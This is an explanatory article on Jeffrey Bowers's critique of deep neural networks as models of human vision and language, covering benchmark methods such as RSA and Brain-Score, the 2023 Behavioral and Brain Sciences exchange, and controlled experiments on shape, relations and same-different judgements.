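# Jeffrey Bowers's critique of deep networks as models of the human mind

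## Who Jeffrey Bowers is and what he claims

Jeffrey Bowers is a professor of psychology at the University of Bristol who studies perception, memory and language using behavioural experiments and computer models. Since the mid-2010s, much of his work has dealt with deep neural networks (DNNs), which are layered networks of simple units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. Many researchers in neuroscience and computer science describe DNNs as the best current models of human vision, and some make a similar claim about language. Bowers thinks these claims rest on the wrong kind of evidence, and that the networks mostly fail to behave like people in ordinary psychological experiments. The fullest statement of his case is *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), an article with thirteen authors that drew 29 published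 commentaries.

### Earlier work

Bowers writes on his research page that he spent much of his early career studying priming, in which people identify a word or picture faster or more accurately if they encountered it a few minutes earlier. Even amnesic patients who cannot remember the first encounter show priming. Bowers argued that it is a form of perceptual learning, a view most memory researchers did not share.

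One of his studies of word learning shows how he thinks about evidence. People seem to read a word faster if they learned it young. But words learned young are mostly common words, so frequency is a confound, a feature that varies together with the one of interest and might explain the whole effect. Bowers and his co-authors therefore looked for words that people had learned late but read often. A chemist, for example, may have read "carbon" far more often than "dragon" but learned it later. The experts they tested read the technical words of their own fields no faster than the early-learned words, despite the extra practice, so the age of learning seems to have its own effect.

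Bowers has been interested in neural networks since the start of his career. He took his PhD at Arizona in the early 1990s, when psychologists were still arguing about parallel distributed processing (PDP), the small neural networks of the 1980s. Much of the argument was about whether the mind needs symbols, parts that keep their identity from one context to the next and combine into complex representations. PDP modellers denied that it does, but Bowers has argued for the symbolic view. He has also defended "grandmother cells", single neurons that each code for one familiar word, object or face, an idea that most of the field dismisses. He had therefore taken a side in the dispute over PDP before he turned to deep neural networks.

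In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis criticised a different modelling programme, based on the theory that minds and brains are close to optimal statistical reasoners. According to this theory, someone who sees a familiar-looking figure across campus uses Bayes's rule to combine how much the figure looks like a friend with how likely the friend was to be there. To model this, a researcher has to choose numbers for the prior expectation, the fit of the evidence and the penalty for error. Bowers and Davis argued that these choices leave so much freedom that a modeller can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They called the models "just-so stories" because, if the data had been the opposite, a different Bayesian model would have supported the same conclusion. They added that the Bayesian models rarely predicted data better than simpler rivals,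 and that there was little or no evidence that neurons compute in this way. They did not object to Bayesian statistics as a tool.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had misdescribed why and how researchers use Bayesian models, and had not compared the framework with specific alternatives. The later dispute over DNNs is similar. Bowers says that a good fit to data proves less than the modellers think, and some of the modellers ask what he would use instead of DNNs.

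Bowers turned to DNNs with a European Research Council grant of about 2.5 million euros for a project called "Generalisation in Mind and Machine", which ran from September 2017 to August 2022. The project compared how people and networks generalise to cases unlike those they learned from, in vision, memory, language, reasoning and game playing. Supporters of the symbolic view say that this kind of generalisation needs symbols. One strand of the project focused on tasks for which symbols are supposed to be necessary, according to its objective in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research. If a non-symbolic network had succeeded on these tasks, it would have undermined a main motivation for the symbolic view, which Bowers favours. Other strands looked at tasks where psychologists already know human performance well, and at learning algorithms that might make symbolic networks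 biologically plausible.

### The claim he disputes

A DNN for vision takes in the pixel values of a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the values it receives by its connection strengths, adds up the products and passes on a result. Later layers do the same with the output of the layer before, and the last layer gives a score to each possible category, such as "cat" or "teapot". During training, an algorithm works through a large set of labelled photographs and gradually adjusts the strengths so that the right category scores higher. Nobody specifies which visual features the network should use, so it may end up using the same ones as people, or others that happen to work.

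These networks were very good at the task by the late 2010s. In ImageNet, a yearly contest, programs sorted images into a thousand categories of object, drawing on more than a million photographs. In its last year, 2017, 29 of the 38 competing teams scored above 95 percent, as good as people or better. The models psychologists had built typically could not identify objects in photographs at all.

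Bowers and colleagues quote a string of papers that go on from this success to a claim about people and other primates, such as a 2021 article by Mehrer and colleagues that calls DNNs "the current best models of visual information processing in the primate brain". They trace the claim to three sets of findings:

- DNNs classify photographs more accurately than any other model.
- DNNs do best at predicting the pattern of errors that people make when they classify objects.
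- DNNs do best at predicting brain signals, such as the firing of single cells in monkeys or brain scans of people, in response to the same images.

Classification accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model resembles human vision, since a machine could reach the right answer in many ways. The argument for a resemblance therefore depends mostly on the models' predictions of errors and brain signals. Researchers who rely on these predictions assume that, other things being equal, a model that predicts the data better is closer to human vision.

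In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers* (2023), Bowers said he was struck by how little psychology such papers cited. Many of the PDP modellers of the 1980s were psychologists and tried to explain psychological findings. The new wave came out of computer science and began around 2012 with AlexNet, a network that made a large advance in image classification. The researchers who then related such networks to people looked mainly at brain activity. Bowers asked how anyone could call something the best model of human vision while ignoring a hundred years of research on the subject.

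### Prediction, control and severity

His argument depends on a distinction between two ways of testing a model. One is the controlled experiment, in which a researcher changes one factor on purpose and compares the results across conditions to test a hypothesis. For example, people might name objects from photographs and from line drawings of the same objects, under the same viewing conditions. The drawings keep the outline but lose the colour and surface texture, so if people name them nearly as well as the photographs, they must be able to rely on shape. A researcher can then give both sets of images to a DNN and see whether its performance holds up in the same way.

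Now suppose the researcher pools the photographs and drawings and reports a single figure for how well the network predicts people's answers. Bowers and colleagues call this a prediction-based experiment. It measures how well a model predicts human or brain data overall, but doesn't show what drives the prediction. A network that copes with the photographs and fails on the drawings could still get a respectable score. Something like this has happened with Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks vision models by how well they predict primate brain recordings and behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues ran the comparison of photographs and drawings, among many others, in 2021, but Brain-Score averages over all their conditions.

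Bowers accepts that prediction-based studies vary the model, since researchers run many networks on one dataset and see which does best. But the networks usually differ in several respects at once, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Even when two networks differ in only one respect, researchers cannot tell from the score which properties of the images produced it. Bowers does not object to prediction itself. A model tested in a controlled experiment also has to predict how the results will change from one condition to the next.

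Bowers thinks the best evidence for a model is that it survives severe tests, a term he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. For example, ordinary photographs are a poor test of the claim that a certain DNN recognises objects by their shape, as people do. Cats have a typical shape and typical fur, so a network that relied on fur alone would also pass. Line drawings are a much more severe test, because a network that relied on fur would probably fail.

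### What he claims, exactly

Bowers and colleagues conclude that current DNNs are not good models of human object recognition, let alone the best. They argue that DNNs account for almost no findings from psychology, and that researchers rarely compare them with theories that account for many. They also conclude that researchers who want human-like DNNs should work on explaining the key experimental results instead of competing for the best predictions.

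The complaint about method is separate from the verdict on current networks. The complaint is that prediction-based experiments cannot establish that a network works like a person. If this is right, it applies to any future network that researchers judge in the same way, even one that does work like a person. The verdict, that current DNNs work differently from people, is an empirical finding about the networks that existed in 2022. It depends on the quality of the experiments behind it, and a newer network could overturn it.

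Both points concern whether the networks explain how people see, not how well they perform. The article calls DNNs "an extraordinary engineering success story", and in the interview with Brain Inspired Bowers called the classification of photographs "an amazing engineering feat". But a network that named every photograph correctly would still leave his question open. On his University of Bristol staff page, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, he now makes the same case about both vision and language, arguing that researchers draw causal conclusions from correlational studies and should manipulate variables before drawing any strong conclusion.

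### The 2023 exchange, and whether he wants DNNs abandoned

The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes a "target article" with short commentaries by other researchers and the authors' response. It went online in December 2022, and the full 77-page exchange came out in 2023. The commentators' opinions varied widely. The makers of Brain-Score and other leading figures in the comparison of DNNs with brains defended the networks as the best models available. At the other extreme, Gur wrote that DNNs and the visual system "are not even on the same playing field".

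In their response, Bowers and colleagues wrote that most commentators agreed that current DNNs do poorly on many psychological findings and that psychology should have a central role in building better models. They were surprised, though, that few commentators addressed their main argument, that confounds can produce good predictions.

Several commentators did take up something else. Yovel and Abudarham wrote that the authors "propose that psychologists should abandon DNNs as models of human vision". Love and Mok accused them of "jettisoning" deep-learning models in favour of "toy models" judged against a checklist of laboratory findings. Hermann and colleagues thought that they took the failures of networks trained on ImageNet as support for giving up DNN architectures altogether. Bowers and his co-authors replied that they had said nothing of the kind, and pointed to the part of the target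 article that recommends four approaches:

1. Keep the standard DNNs that classify photographs well, but change their architectures, learning rules and training so that they account for key results from controlled experiments.
2. Set aside DNNs built for engineering goals and design networks to explain psychological phenomena directly. The article's example is the work of Stephen Grossberg, whose networks reproduce a range of visual illusions and learn new categories quickly without losing old ones, but cannot classify photographs.
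3. Build models that can do what current DNNs find hard, such as visual reasoning and generalising to new kinds of input, perhaps by adding symbolic machinery, and then check whether they do it as people do.
4. Let evolutionary algorithms produce networks and see whether human-like solutions emerge. The authors warn that there is no particular reason why they should.

Bowers is right on the literal question. The list opens with keeping DNNs and modifying them, which is roughly what Hermann and colleagues, and Yovel and Abudarham, asked for. He told Brain Inspired in April 2023 that "the goal isn't to somehow reject them" and that he wants to improve them. His laboratory works on this by adding biological constraints to networks and changing what they train on. A paper listed on his University of Bristol page reports that networks trained to identify words give a "surprisingly good account"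 of one set of human priming effects.

Still, the misreading has some basis in the target article, which uses the word "abandon" in its passage on networks like Grossberg's, where it refers to DNNs built for engineering purposes. Bowers and his co-authors are also lukewarm about their opening recommendation. They say it is unclear whether modified DNNs will succeed, and that the attempt is worth making "if only to highlight how very different approaches are needed". They also hold that Grossberg's models give more insight into human vision than the DNNs at the top of the Brain-Score rankings.

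Love and Mok disagree with him mainly about that last judgement. They think a model of object recognition must first be able to recognise objects, and that worrying about fine laboratory effects before then is like worrying about the window tint of a car that has no engine. Bowers and his co-authors answer that the ability to handle photographs is "a perk, not a barrier to entry", and that a model should be judged by whether it explains experimental results.

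## What benchmark scores can and cannot show

Researchers compare a DNN with a brain by showing both the same images, recording their responses, and scoring how similar the responses are. Most of the scores that Bowers disputes come from two methods. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates how far apart each system's responses to different images are, then compares those distances between the two systems. Neural predictivity measures how well the network's activity predicts the brain's.

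### How RSA works

An RSA has four steps:

1. Show both systems the same images and record a pattern of activity for each image, such as the firing rates of a group of neurons or the activations of the units in one layer of a network.
2. Within each system, measure how far apart the patterns are for every pair of images.
3. Put each system's distances in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
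4. Correlate the two tables. The correlation is the RSA score.

RSA is convenient because researchers don't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit. They can compare brain scans of people with single-cell recordings from monkeys, or compare either with a network. But the score depends only on the distances, so researchers can't tell from it which features of the images produced them.

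Suppose a brain represents pictures of cats and dogs at a distance of 1, cats and cars at 3, and dogs and cars at 2. A network has learned to name the same pictures using only a small coloured patch pasted onto each one. The patch's position along a line is 0 for cats, 1 for dogs and 3 for cars, and the network's internal distances match the distances between these positions. The table also shows what happens if the dog's patch is moved to 3 and the car's to 1.

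| | Cat–dog | Cat–car | Dog–car | Correlation with brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| Network, patches at 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Network, patches at 0, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The first network gets a perfect score without using any information about cats, dogs or cars, and the second gets the worst possible score even though it works in exactly the same way.

### The patch networks

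Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, did this with real networks and real recordings. They first trained two networks of the same design to classify small photographs, one on ordinary photographs and the other on copies in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category. The second network classified the altered photographs perfectly, but did little better than chance without the pixel. When the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the first network's distances between categories, the RSA score between the two networks was close to that of two normally trained networks.

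They then used recordings from macaque inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Majaj and colleagues had made the recordings in 2015, while two monkeys looked at thousands of images. Dujmović and colleagues added a telltale patch to each image and trained networks on the results, and the networks came to rely entirely on the patches. When the patches were arranged to follow the distances in the monkeys' cortex, these networks had the same RSA score as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. The score was much lower with other arrangements, and it was low for all the patch networks when the test images had no patches.

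The researchers needed the distances measured in the monkeys to place the patches, and the monkeys never saw any patches. The experiment therefore shows that a network can get a high RSA score while classifying images in a completely different way from the monkeys, but not that any of the networks people admire got their scores this way.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs can produce the same coincidence without anyone arranging it. Cats look more like dogs than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used only texture might space out the categories in much the same way as one that used only shape. This seems likely to happen to some extent, but experiments with planted pixels can't measure how much it contributes to published scores. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*,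 Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues recommend that researchers using RSA manipulate their images to remove such confounds.

Some researchers have drawn strong conclusions from RSA. Dujmović and colleagues quote Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist who helped develop the method, as concluding that DNNs learn representations "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex". They add that many authors mean only that the distances between representations are similar. The patch networks do not count against this weaker claim.

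### How neural predictivity works

Brain-Score uses neural predictivity to compare networks with brain recordings. The researcher takes one neuron at a time and uses linear regression to find the weighted sum of the network's units that best fits its responses:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Each *a* is the activation of one unit for a given image, and the regression chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researcher then applies the same weights to images left out of the fitting and checks how well the sum predicts the neuron's response to them. The researcher combines the results for many neurons into a single score, and usually compares it with the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could get given the noise in the recordings.

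The regression can give little or no weight to units that don't help, so a network with more varied activity has an advantage whether or not it works like a brain. Bowers and colleagues cite Elmoznino and Bonner, who found in 2022 that networks whose activity varies along more independent dimensions better predict activity in the visual cortex of both macaques and people. This held after they controlled for the number of units, the depth of the layer and the type of training. Even untrained networks, which cannot identify anything, often predict this activity fairly well.

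Confounds can raise this score too. In work unpublished when the target article appeared, Dujmović and his co-authors found that patch networks predicted the responses of macaque neurons far better when the images contained the patches. This time the arrangement of the patches made no difference, presumably because the regression does not compare distances.

In March 2026, Muzellec and Kar published a test called reverse predictivity, which measures how well neurons predict a network's units, rather than how well the units predict neurons. Having many features with no counterpart in the brain should lower a network's reverse score but need not lower its ordinary one. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports experiments that narrowed the gap between the two scores by changing how networks arrange their representations during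 training. The gap narrowed mostly because the reverse score rose, and the networks' activity also became lower-dimensional. Together with Elmoznino and Bonner's result, this suggests that some of what helps a network predict neurons is unrelated to how closely it resembles them.

### Prediction and mechanism

Bowers's main objection in principle is that good prediction does not imply a shared mechanism. In an example he borrows from Guest and Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work in entirely different ways.

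Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can match people on thousands of varied images without working like them, because DNNs often rely on shortcuts, which are confounds that help solve a task but that people would not use. This is their answer to the objection that such a network probably does work like people, since coincidences on that scale are rare. In 2020, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers inserted single pixels or clouds of pixels into photographs, so that either the pixels or the pictured object would reveal the category. The networks learned to use the pixels, even when a person could barely see them.

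Bradley Love and Robert Mok offer two studies from Love's laboratory in reply. The first introduces a training method for avoiding shortcuts. A small, weak network classifies the images, and those it classifies easily count for less when the main network trains, on the theory that they probably contain a shortcut. In their response to the commentaries, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object that the method would fail on Malhotra's images, because the pixel that served as the shortcut was in 80 to 100 percent of them. They add that some shortcuts are too complicated for a weak network to find, and that people do use some simple features.

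In the second study, Sexton and Love tested for more than a correlation. They recorded brain responses to images, applied a linear transformation, and used the result to replace the activity in a middle layer of a DNN. The network still recognised objects with above-chance accuracy, which they took as evidence that its representations are similar to the brain's. Bowers and colleagues note that, according to the supplementary material, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to under 10 percent in one experiment and from about 58 percent to under 2 percent in another.

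The fall in accuracy may be due more to the recordings than to the network. Brain recordings are noisy and incomplete, so accuracy might collapse even if the brain and the network represented objects in the same way. Bowers's other objection is harder to answer. If texture and shape are correlated in the images, a linear transformation could convert the brain's information about shape into a form that a texture-based network can use. The network would then recognise some objects without representing them as the brain does.

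### What a modeller learns from a score

The second objection in principle is that even an accurate score gives little theoretical insight. The gap between a network's score and the noise ceiling does not show how to improve the network. The problem could be the images it trained on, its architecture or its learning rule. By contrast, when a network fails an experiment on shape, the modeller can see what needs fixing.

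Bowers uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, Bowers and his co-authors hold that beating other models at prediction does not meet even the weakest standard of evidence. A ranking would look the same whether its best model was good or bad.

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (2023), Golan, Taylor and colleagues call the contrast between benchmarks and controlled experiments "a false dichotomy". Both test a model's predictions. In their view, controlled experiments answer specific questions but reflect the experimenter's theory and may miss what makes vision difficult in realistic conditions. Studies with large numbers of natural images are broader and can compare many models, but may not reveal which mechanism is right. Golan and colleagues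 want models that account for data from both kinds of test and from the many kinds in between.

Bowers and colleagues reply that there is nothing in between, because an experiment either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or it doesn't. They also deny that natural images are neutral, since different sets of images give different results. They point out that the two discoveries Golan and colleagues say spurred progress came from controlled experiments. One was that DNNs rely on texture, and the other was that small, deliberate changes to an image can fool them.

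Bowers is right about where those discoveries came from, but the dichotomy he draws is too strict. Golan and colleagues mention "controversial stimuli", images that a researcher generates so that two models will classify them differently. People then classify the images, and at least one model must fail to match their answers. The images test one hypothesis against another, which is most of what Bowers wants from an experiment, although they don't isolate one factor such as shape.

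### Must a model handle photographs?

The third objection in principle is that benchmarks admit only image-computable models, which take photographs as input. This excludes most theories from psychology. The main example in the target article is recognition-by-components, Irving Biederman's 1987 theory that people recognise an object from its parts and how they fit together. In 1992 he and John Hummel, who also co-wrote the target article, built a neural network called JIM based on this theory. JIM recognises simple line drawings, and its later versions account for findings such as people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. It cannot process photographs, so it cannot be tested on benchmarks that use them.

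Many commentators saw nothing wrong with requiring models of vision to process images. Spratling wrote that this seemed to him "a minimum requirement for a model of vision", and that models which cannot scale up to images are not worth evaluating. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, complained that Bowers disputes the leading models "without producing alternatives" and prefers a fragmented approach with a separate model for each phenomenon. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, took a middle position, arguing that a model of vision should provide explanations, make predictions and process images, and that researchers should not sacrifice any of these for the others.

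Bowers and colleagues answer that they listed many alternatives, which are overlooked because none can process photographs. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of AlexNet, was working on models that represent objects as wholes made of parts, and that these could not process ordinary photographs either. They also cite an argument by the neuroscientists Rust and Movshon that simple artificial images are better for testing hypotheses, because researchers don't understand the statistics of natural images well enough to control them.

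Golan and colleagues make the best opposing argument, which is that a model that accepts any image makes a prediction about any image, so researchers can keep finding new ways to prove it wrong. Much of the evidence against DNNs comes from experiments that tested them on strange pictures. Researchers cannot run most of those tests on JIM, so the results cannot count against it. This is a good reason to want image-computable models, but it doesn't show that the existing ones explain human vision better than JIM does, and neither does a ranking that excludes JIM.

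### Brain-Score in 2022 and since

Bowers and colleagues also had practical complaints about Brain-Score as it stood in 2022, when researchers had submitted more than 200 networks. Its score for IT cortex came from five studies, which together used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. It had two benchmarks for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and networks' scores on the two correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first, among the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, outside the top 110. An average of two such scores is weak evidence of how well the network models V1. Some older, purpose-built models of V1 did substantially better than the deep networks on Brain-Score's own data.

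Results outside Brain-Score were also less impressive than the early reports. In 2021, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used a more powerful brain-scanning design and found much lower RSA scores. Earlier studies had reported that a network's early layers match early visual areas and its later layers match later ones. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found a good match only between early layers and V1 for familiar objects, and no good match at any layer for unfamiliar ones.

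The choice of measure affects comparisons of behaviour too. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether networks and people made mistakes on the same images. They found almost no agreement beyond chance, even for CORnet-S, a network with one of the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. A year later, networks trained on much larger datasets agreed with people more, but still much less than people agreed with one another.

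DiCarlo and colleagues, writing for the makers of Brain-Score, accused Bowers of shunning public benchmarks and said they were adding new comparisons between models and people. Bowers and colleagues were baffled, since they were building MindSet, an open test suite drawn from psychological experiments. They complained that DiCarlo and colleagues had not answered the point about confounds. They welcomed the plan to add a controlled study of shape, provided that Brain-Score assessed how well a model explains the effect of each manipulation and not just its overall accuracy.

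The counts of monkeys and benchmarks are now out of date. By August 2026, according to MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Brain-Score* page, the platform compared models with brain activity and behaviour across dozens of datasets and had expanded to language. It also had a benchmark for Gestalt perception, the way people group parts of a scene into wholes. In the title of a conference paper presented that month, Dujmović and colleagues said that networks that do well on this benchmark "do not support human-like Gestalt processing". Brain-Score now covers some of the phenomena Bowers wanted it to cover, but his collaborators still dispute what a good score means.

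Other researchers also have doubts about the rankings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that recent work has found them fragile and poor at telling models apart. It proposes looking at how each brain region relates to all the others instead of relying on one score per region. *New preprint* (2025), from EPFL, the Swiss university where Brain-Score's founder Martin Schrimpf now works, reports that as vision models get larger in scale, they keep matching human behaviour better, but their match with brain recordings levels off. This undercuts the hope that better AI would automatically produce better models of the brain, though the behavioural result favours the DNNs.

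### Predicting the brain's response to language

Bowers makes the same argument about large language models (LLMs), DNNs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. In a 2022 study, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King used the activity of GPT-2, an early LLM, to predict brain scans of people listening to 70 minutes of short stories. Bowers and colleagues report that the correlation between the predicted and actual signals approached 0.02. They describe this as about 0.004 of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is 0.0004, or 0.04 percent. If the correlation is right, they have overstated the model's success tenfold, which works against their own argument. A share of 0.004 would need a correlation of about 0.06.

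Caucheteux and colleagues also found that the predictions were better when listeners had understood a story better, with a correlation of 0.50. They concluded that language models help clarify how the brain understands language. Bowers and colleagues object that nobody manipulated the stories to test a hypothesis, so something else, such as how common the words were, might explain the correlation.

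A model may be good even if its correlation with brain scans is tiny, because most of the variance in a scan is noise that no model could predict. Researchers therefore often report how much of the *explainable* variance a model predicts, meaning the part that is reliable enough to predict. By this measure, Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best LLMs predicted nearly 100 percent of the brain's response to written sentences, and they suggested that an adequate model of language in the brain might be close. Bowers and colleagues found in the appendices that only 4 to 10 percent of the total variance was explainable in three of the four datasets. A perfect score on those datasets leaves at least 90 percent of the variance unaccounted for. It is also a weak test, because very different models could all do well at predicting so little variance.

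The appendices also show that the models predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses slightly better than inside them. This casts doubt on the claim that the predictions succeed because LLMs process language as the brain does. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the correlations may resemble one that another researcher found between the activity of mouse neurons and the price of cryptocurrency. That comparison goes too far, because the mice had no connection with the market, whereas the people in the scanner were reading the same sentences that the models processed. Some property of the sentences probably influences both the brain activity and the models, but the scores do not rule out that this property is as simple as sentence length or how common the words are.

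## What controlled experiments on vision found

Bowers bases his conclusion that current DNNs see differently from people on controlled experiments. He and his colleagues list more than a dozen findings that DNNs failed to match. Four of them show the range of the evidence, and later networks have matched some more easily than others.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known experiment came from outside Bowers's group. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape, as people do, or by surface texture. They first used silhouettes and edge drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did. But networks tend to do badly on any kind of image they were not trained on, so this result alone did not show that they neglected shape.

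The researchers therefore used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as one with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9 percent of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Ten other people still showed a substantial bias towards shape when the researchers asked them to ignore the shape and click on the texture.

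Networks rely on texture partly because they can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. One network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A patch network trained on these images scored only 10 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81 percent of the conflict cases, up from 22 percent, so the bias toward texture came largely from the training images.

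Bowers and colleagues accept that training can make networks use shape more, but argue that the networks rely on local contours, while people rely on overall shape. They cite a 2018 study by Baker and others, in which networks classified silhouettes worse when the contours were made jagged, which keeps the overall form, than when the parts were rearranged, which keeps many local curves. People show the opposite pattern. In 2022 Baker and Elder mirror-reversed the top halves of silhouettes, which badly hurt people's performance but hardly affected the networks. Attempts to train the networks to rely on the whole shape failed.

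The texture bias has shrunk in the largest networks since 2018. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a vision network with 22 billion parameters, chose the shape in 87 percent of conflict cases without training on repainted images. Some difference between people and networks remains. Baker, Cutler and colleagues found in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that people were much better than several networks at classifying 3D objects that carried another object's texture.

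### Learning a new kind of object

If people and networks differ only in what they have seen, a network that has learned to rely on shape should keep relying on it when shown new objects. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this with artificial figures built from coloured patches. Each of the five categories had its own overall shape and one other feature that identified it, such as a segment of a certain colour or a patch at a certain location. After training, the researchers showed figures that had only one of the two features, or that combined the shape of one category with the non-shape feature of another.

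Twenty-five people did each version of the task. When the second feature was a patch's location, a segment's colour or the average size of the patches, they relied on shape and learned nothing measurable about the second feature. Tested on that feature alone, they scored between 20 and 24 percent, and guessing would score 20. They still relied on shape when it was present in only 80 percent of the training images and the second feature was present in all of them. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which about half the participants used when it was as good a guide as shape.

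A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs favoured the non-shape feature from the start, and relied on it almost exclusively when it was the better guide. Malhotra and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 that had learned to use shape from the repainted ImageNet, and froze all but the last of its 50 layers. They found that when the two features were equally good guides, shape training made the network use shape more, and in some cases it could classify by either. When the non-shape feature was the better guide, the network preferred it. Bowers and colleagues describe this result as a continued focus on non-shape features, which is less qualified than the account in the original paper.

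The frozen layers must still have carried information about colour and position, which the last layer could use. People can see the coloured segment too, but they don't learn from it. In a further experiment, the figures had no consistent shape. People easily learned to use the colour of the whole figure, scoring 98.67 percent, but stayed at chance with the segment's colour and the patch's location. The network learned all three features. People still failed to learn the segment's colour or the patch's location when the researchers told them which feature to look for and showed each figure for three seconds instead of one.

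Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people may fail because they cannot hold enough colours and categories in working memory. If so, part of the difference concerns memory more than vision, and a network might see as people do but learn the categories more easily because it has no such limit. They also acknowledge that the participants had a lifetime's experience of objects. The result still counts against the idea that shape training alone gives a network a human-like inductive bias (a disposition to learn some things more easily than others). The study used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, so it is weaker evidence about later, much larger networks with other designs.

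### How the parts fit together

In 1996 Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to identify simple figures made of connected lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. For the first kind, they moved one line from above its neighbour to below it, or vice versa. For the second, they moved two lines together, which changed more of the image but left all the above and below relations unchanged. Across five experiments, people often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. A system that compared images pixel by pixel would tend to mistake the first kind for the original more often than the second.

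Bowers and colleagues describe later work in which Malhotra and others trained DNNs on the original figures and tested them on the altered ones. The networks classified both kinds of altered figure as the originals, even after explicit training on such relations. Hummel's theory of vision would predict this result, since it holds that people represent the relations between parts explicitly, and standard DNNs have no mechanism for doing so.

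The failure has persisted in newer networks. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on 15 networks, including some of the highest-ranked on Brain-Score. None showed consistent human-like sensitivity to relations. If anything, changing a relation altered their internal activity slightly less than changing positions did.

By contrast, *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations. This need not conflict with the line-figure results, because a network might learn where a dog's ears usually are without having a general representation of "above" that it could apply to a new figure.

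### Same or different

The fourth experiment used a task that people find trivial, judging whether two items in an image are identical apart from their position. Earlier studies had reported that DNNs could learn this, but their test images closely resembled the training images. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained networks on pairs of irregular outlines and tested them on other kinds of image. The networks could still do the task with regular outlines but tended to fail on straight lines and arrows, which look less like the training images. They failed some tests even after training on every kind of image except the one being tested. So did a relation network, which is designed specifically for reasoning about relations.

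Researchers disagreed about whether the failure meant that convolutional networks were unable in principle to solve the problem. In an article in Nautilus, Puebla said it was "very unlikely" that they would solve it by themselves. Christina Funke, who had worked on the same task, advised caution about saying that such networks could not learn the concept at all. Adam Santoro of DeepMind, who had helped design the relation network, made a similar point.

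Their caution turned out to be right. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that certain transformers, a newer type of network, learned the relation well enough to apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. These transformers had first been trained on large collections of other images. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that the kind of network Puebla doubted also succeeded when trained through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones.

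Puebla and Bowers went on to test other designs. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) examined networks with components meant to help with visual relations. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found that networks that divide a scene into objects generalised better, but still only partly. The 2022 result holds for the networks and training it used, and it exposed a weakness in the earlier tests, but it does not show that DNNs cannot learn the relation. Bowers can still argue that people, unlike the successful networks, need no special training on the task.

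### The successes he accepts

Bowers does not claim that DNNs fail every psychological test. He accepts three results in particular as successes:

- Storrs, Anderson and Fleming found in 2021 that a network could predict how glossy surfaces look to people, including cases where people misjudge them. The network had learned from images without any labels for gloss.
- Kubilius and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks are sensitive to the shape features that matter in Biederman's theory of object recognition. These are features that hardly change with viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved.
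- His own group's word-identification networks account well for form priming, in which a briefly flashed string of letters speeds up recognition of a similar-looking word.

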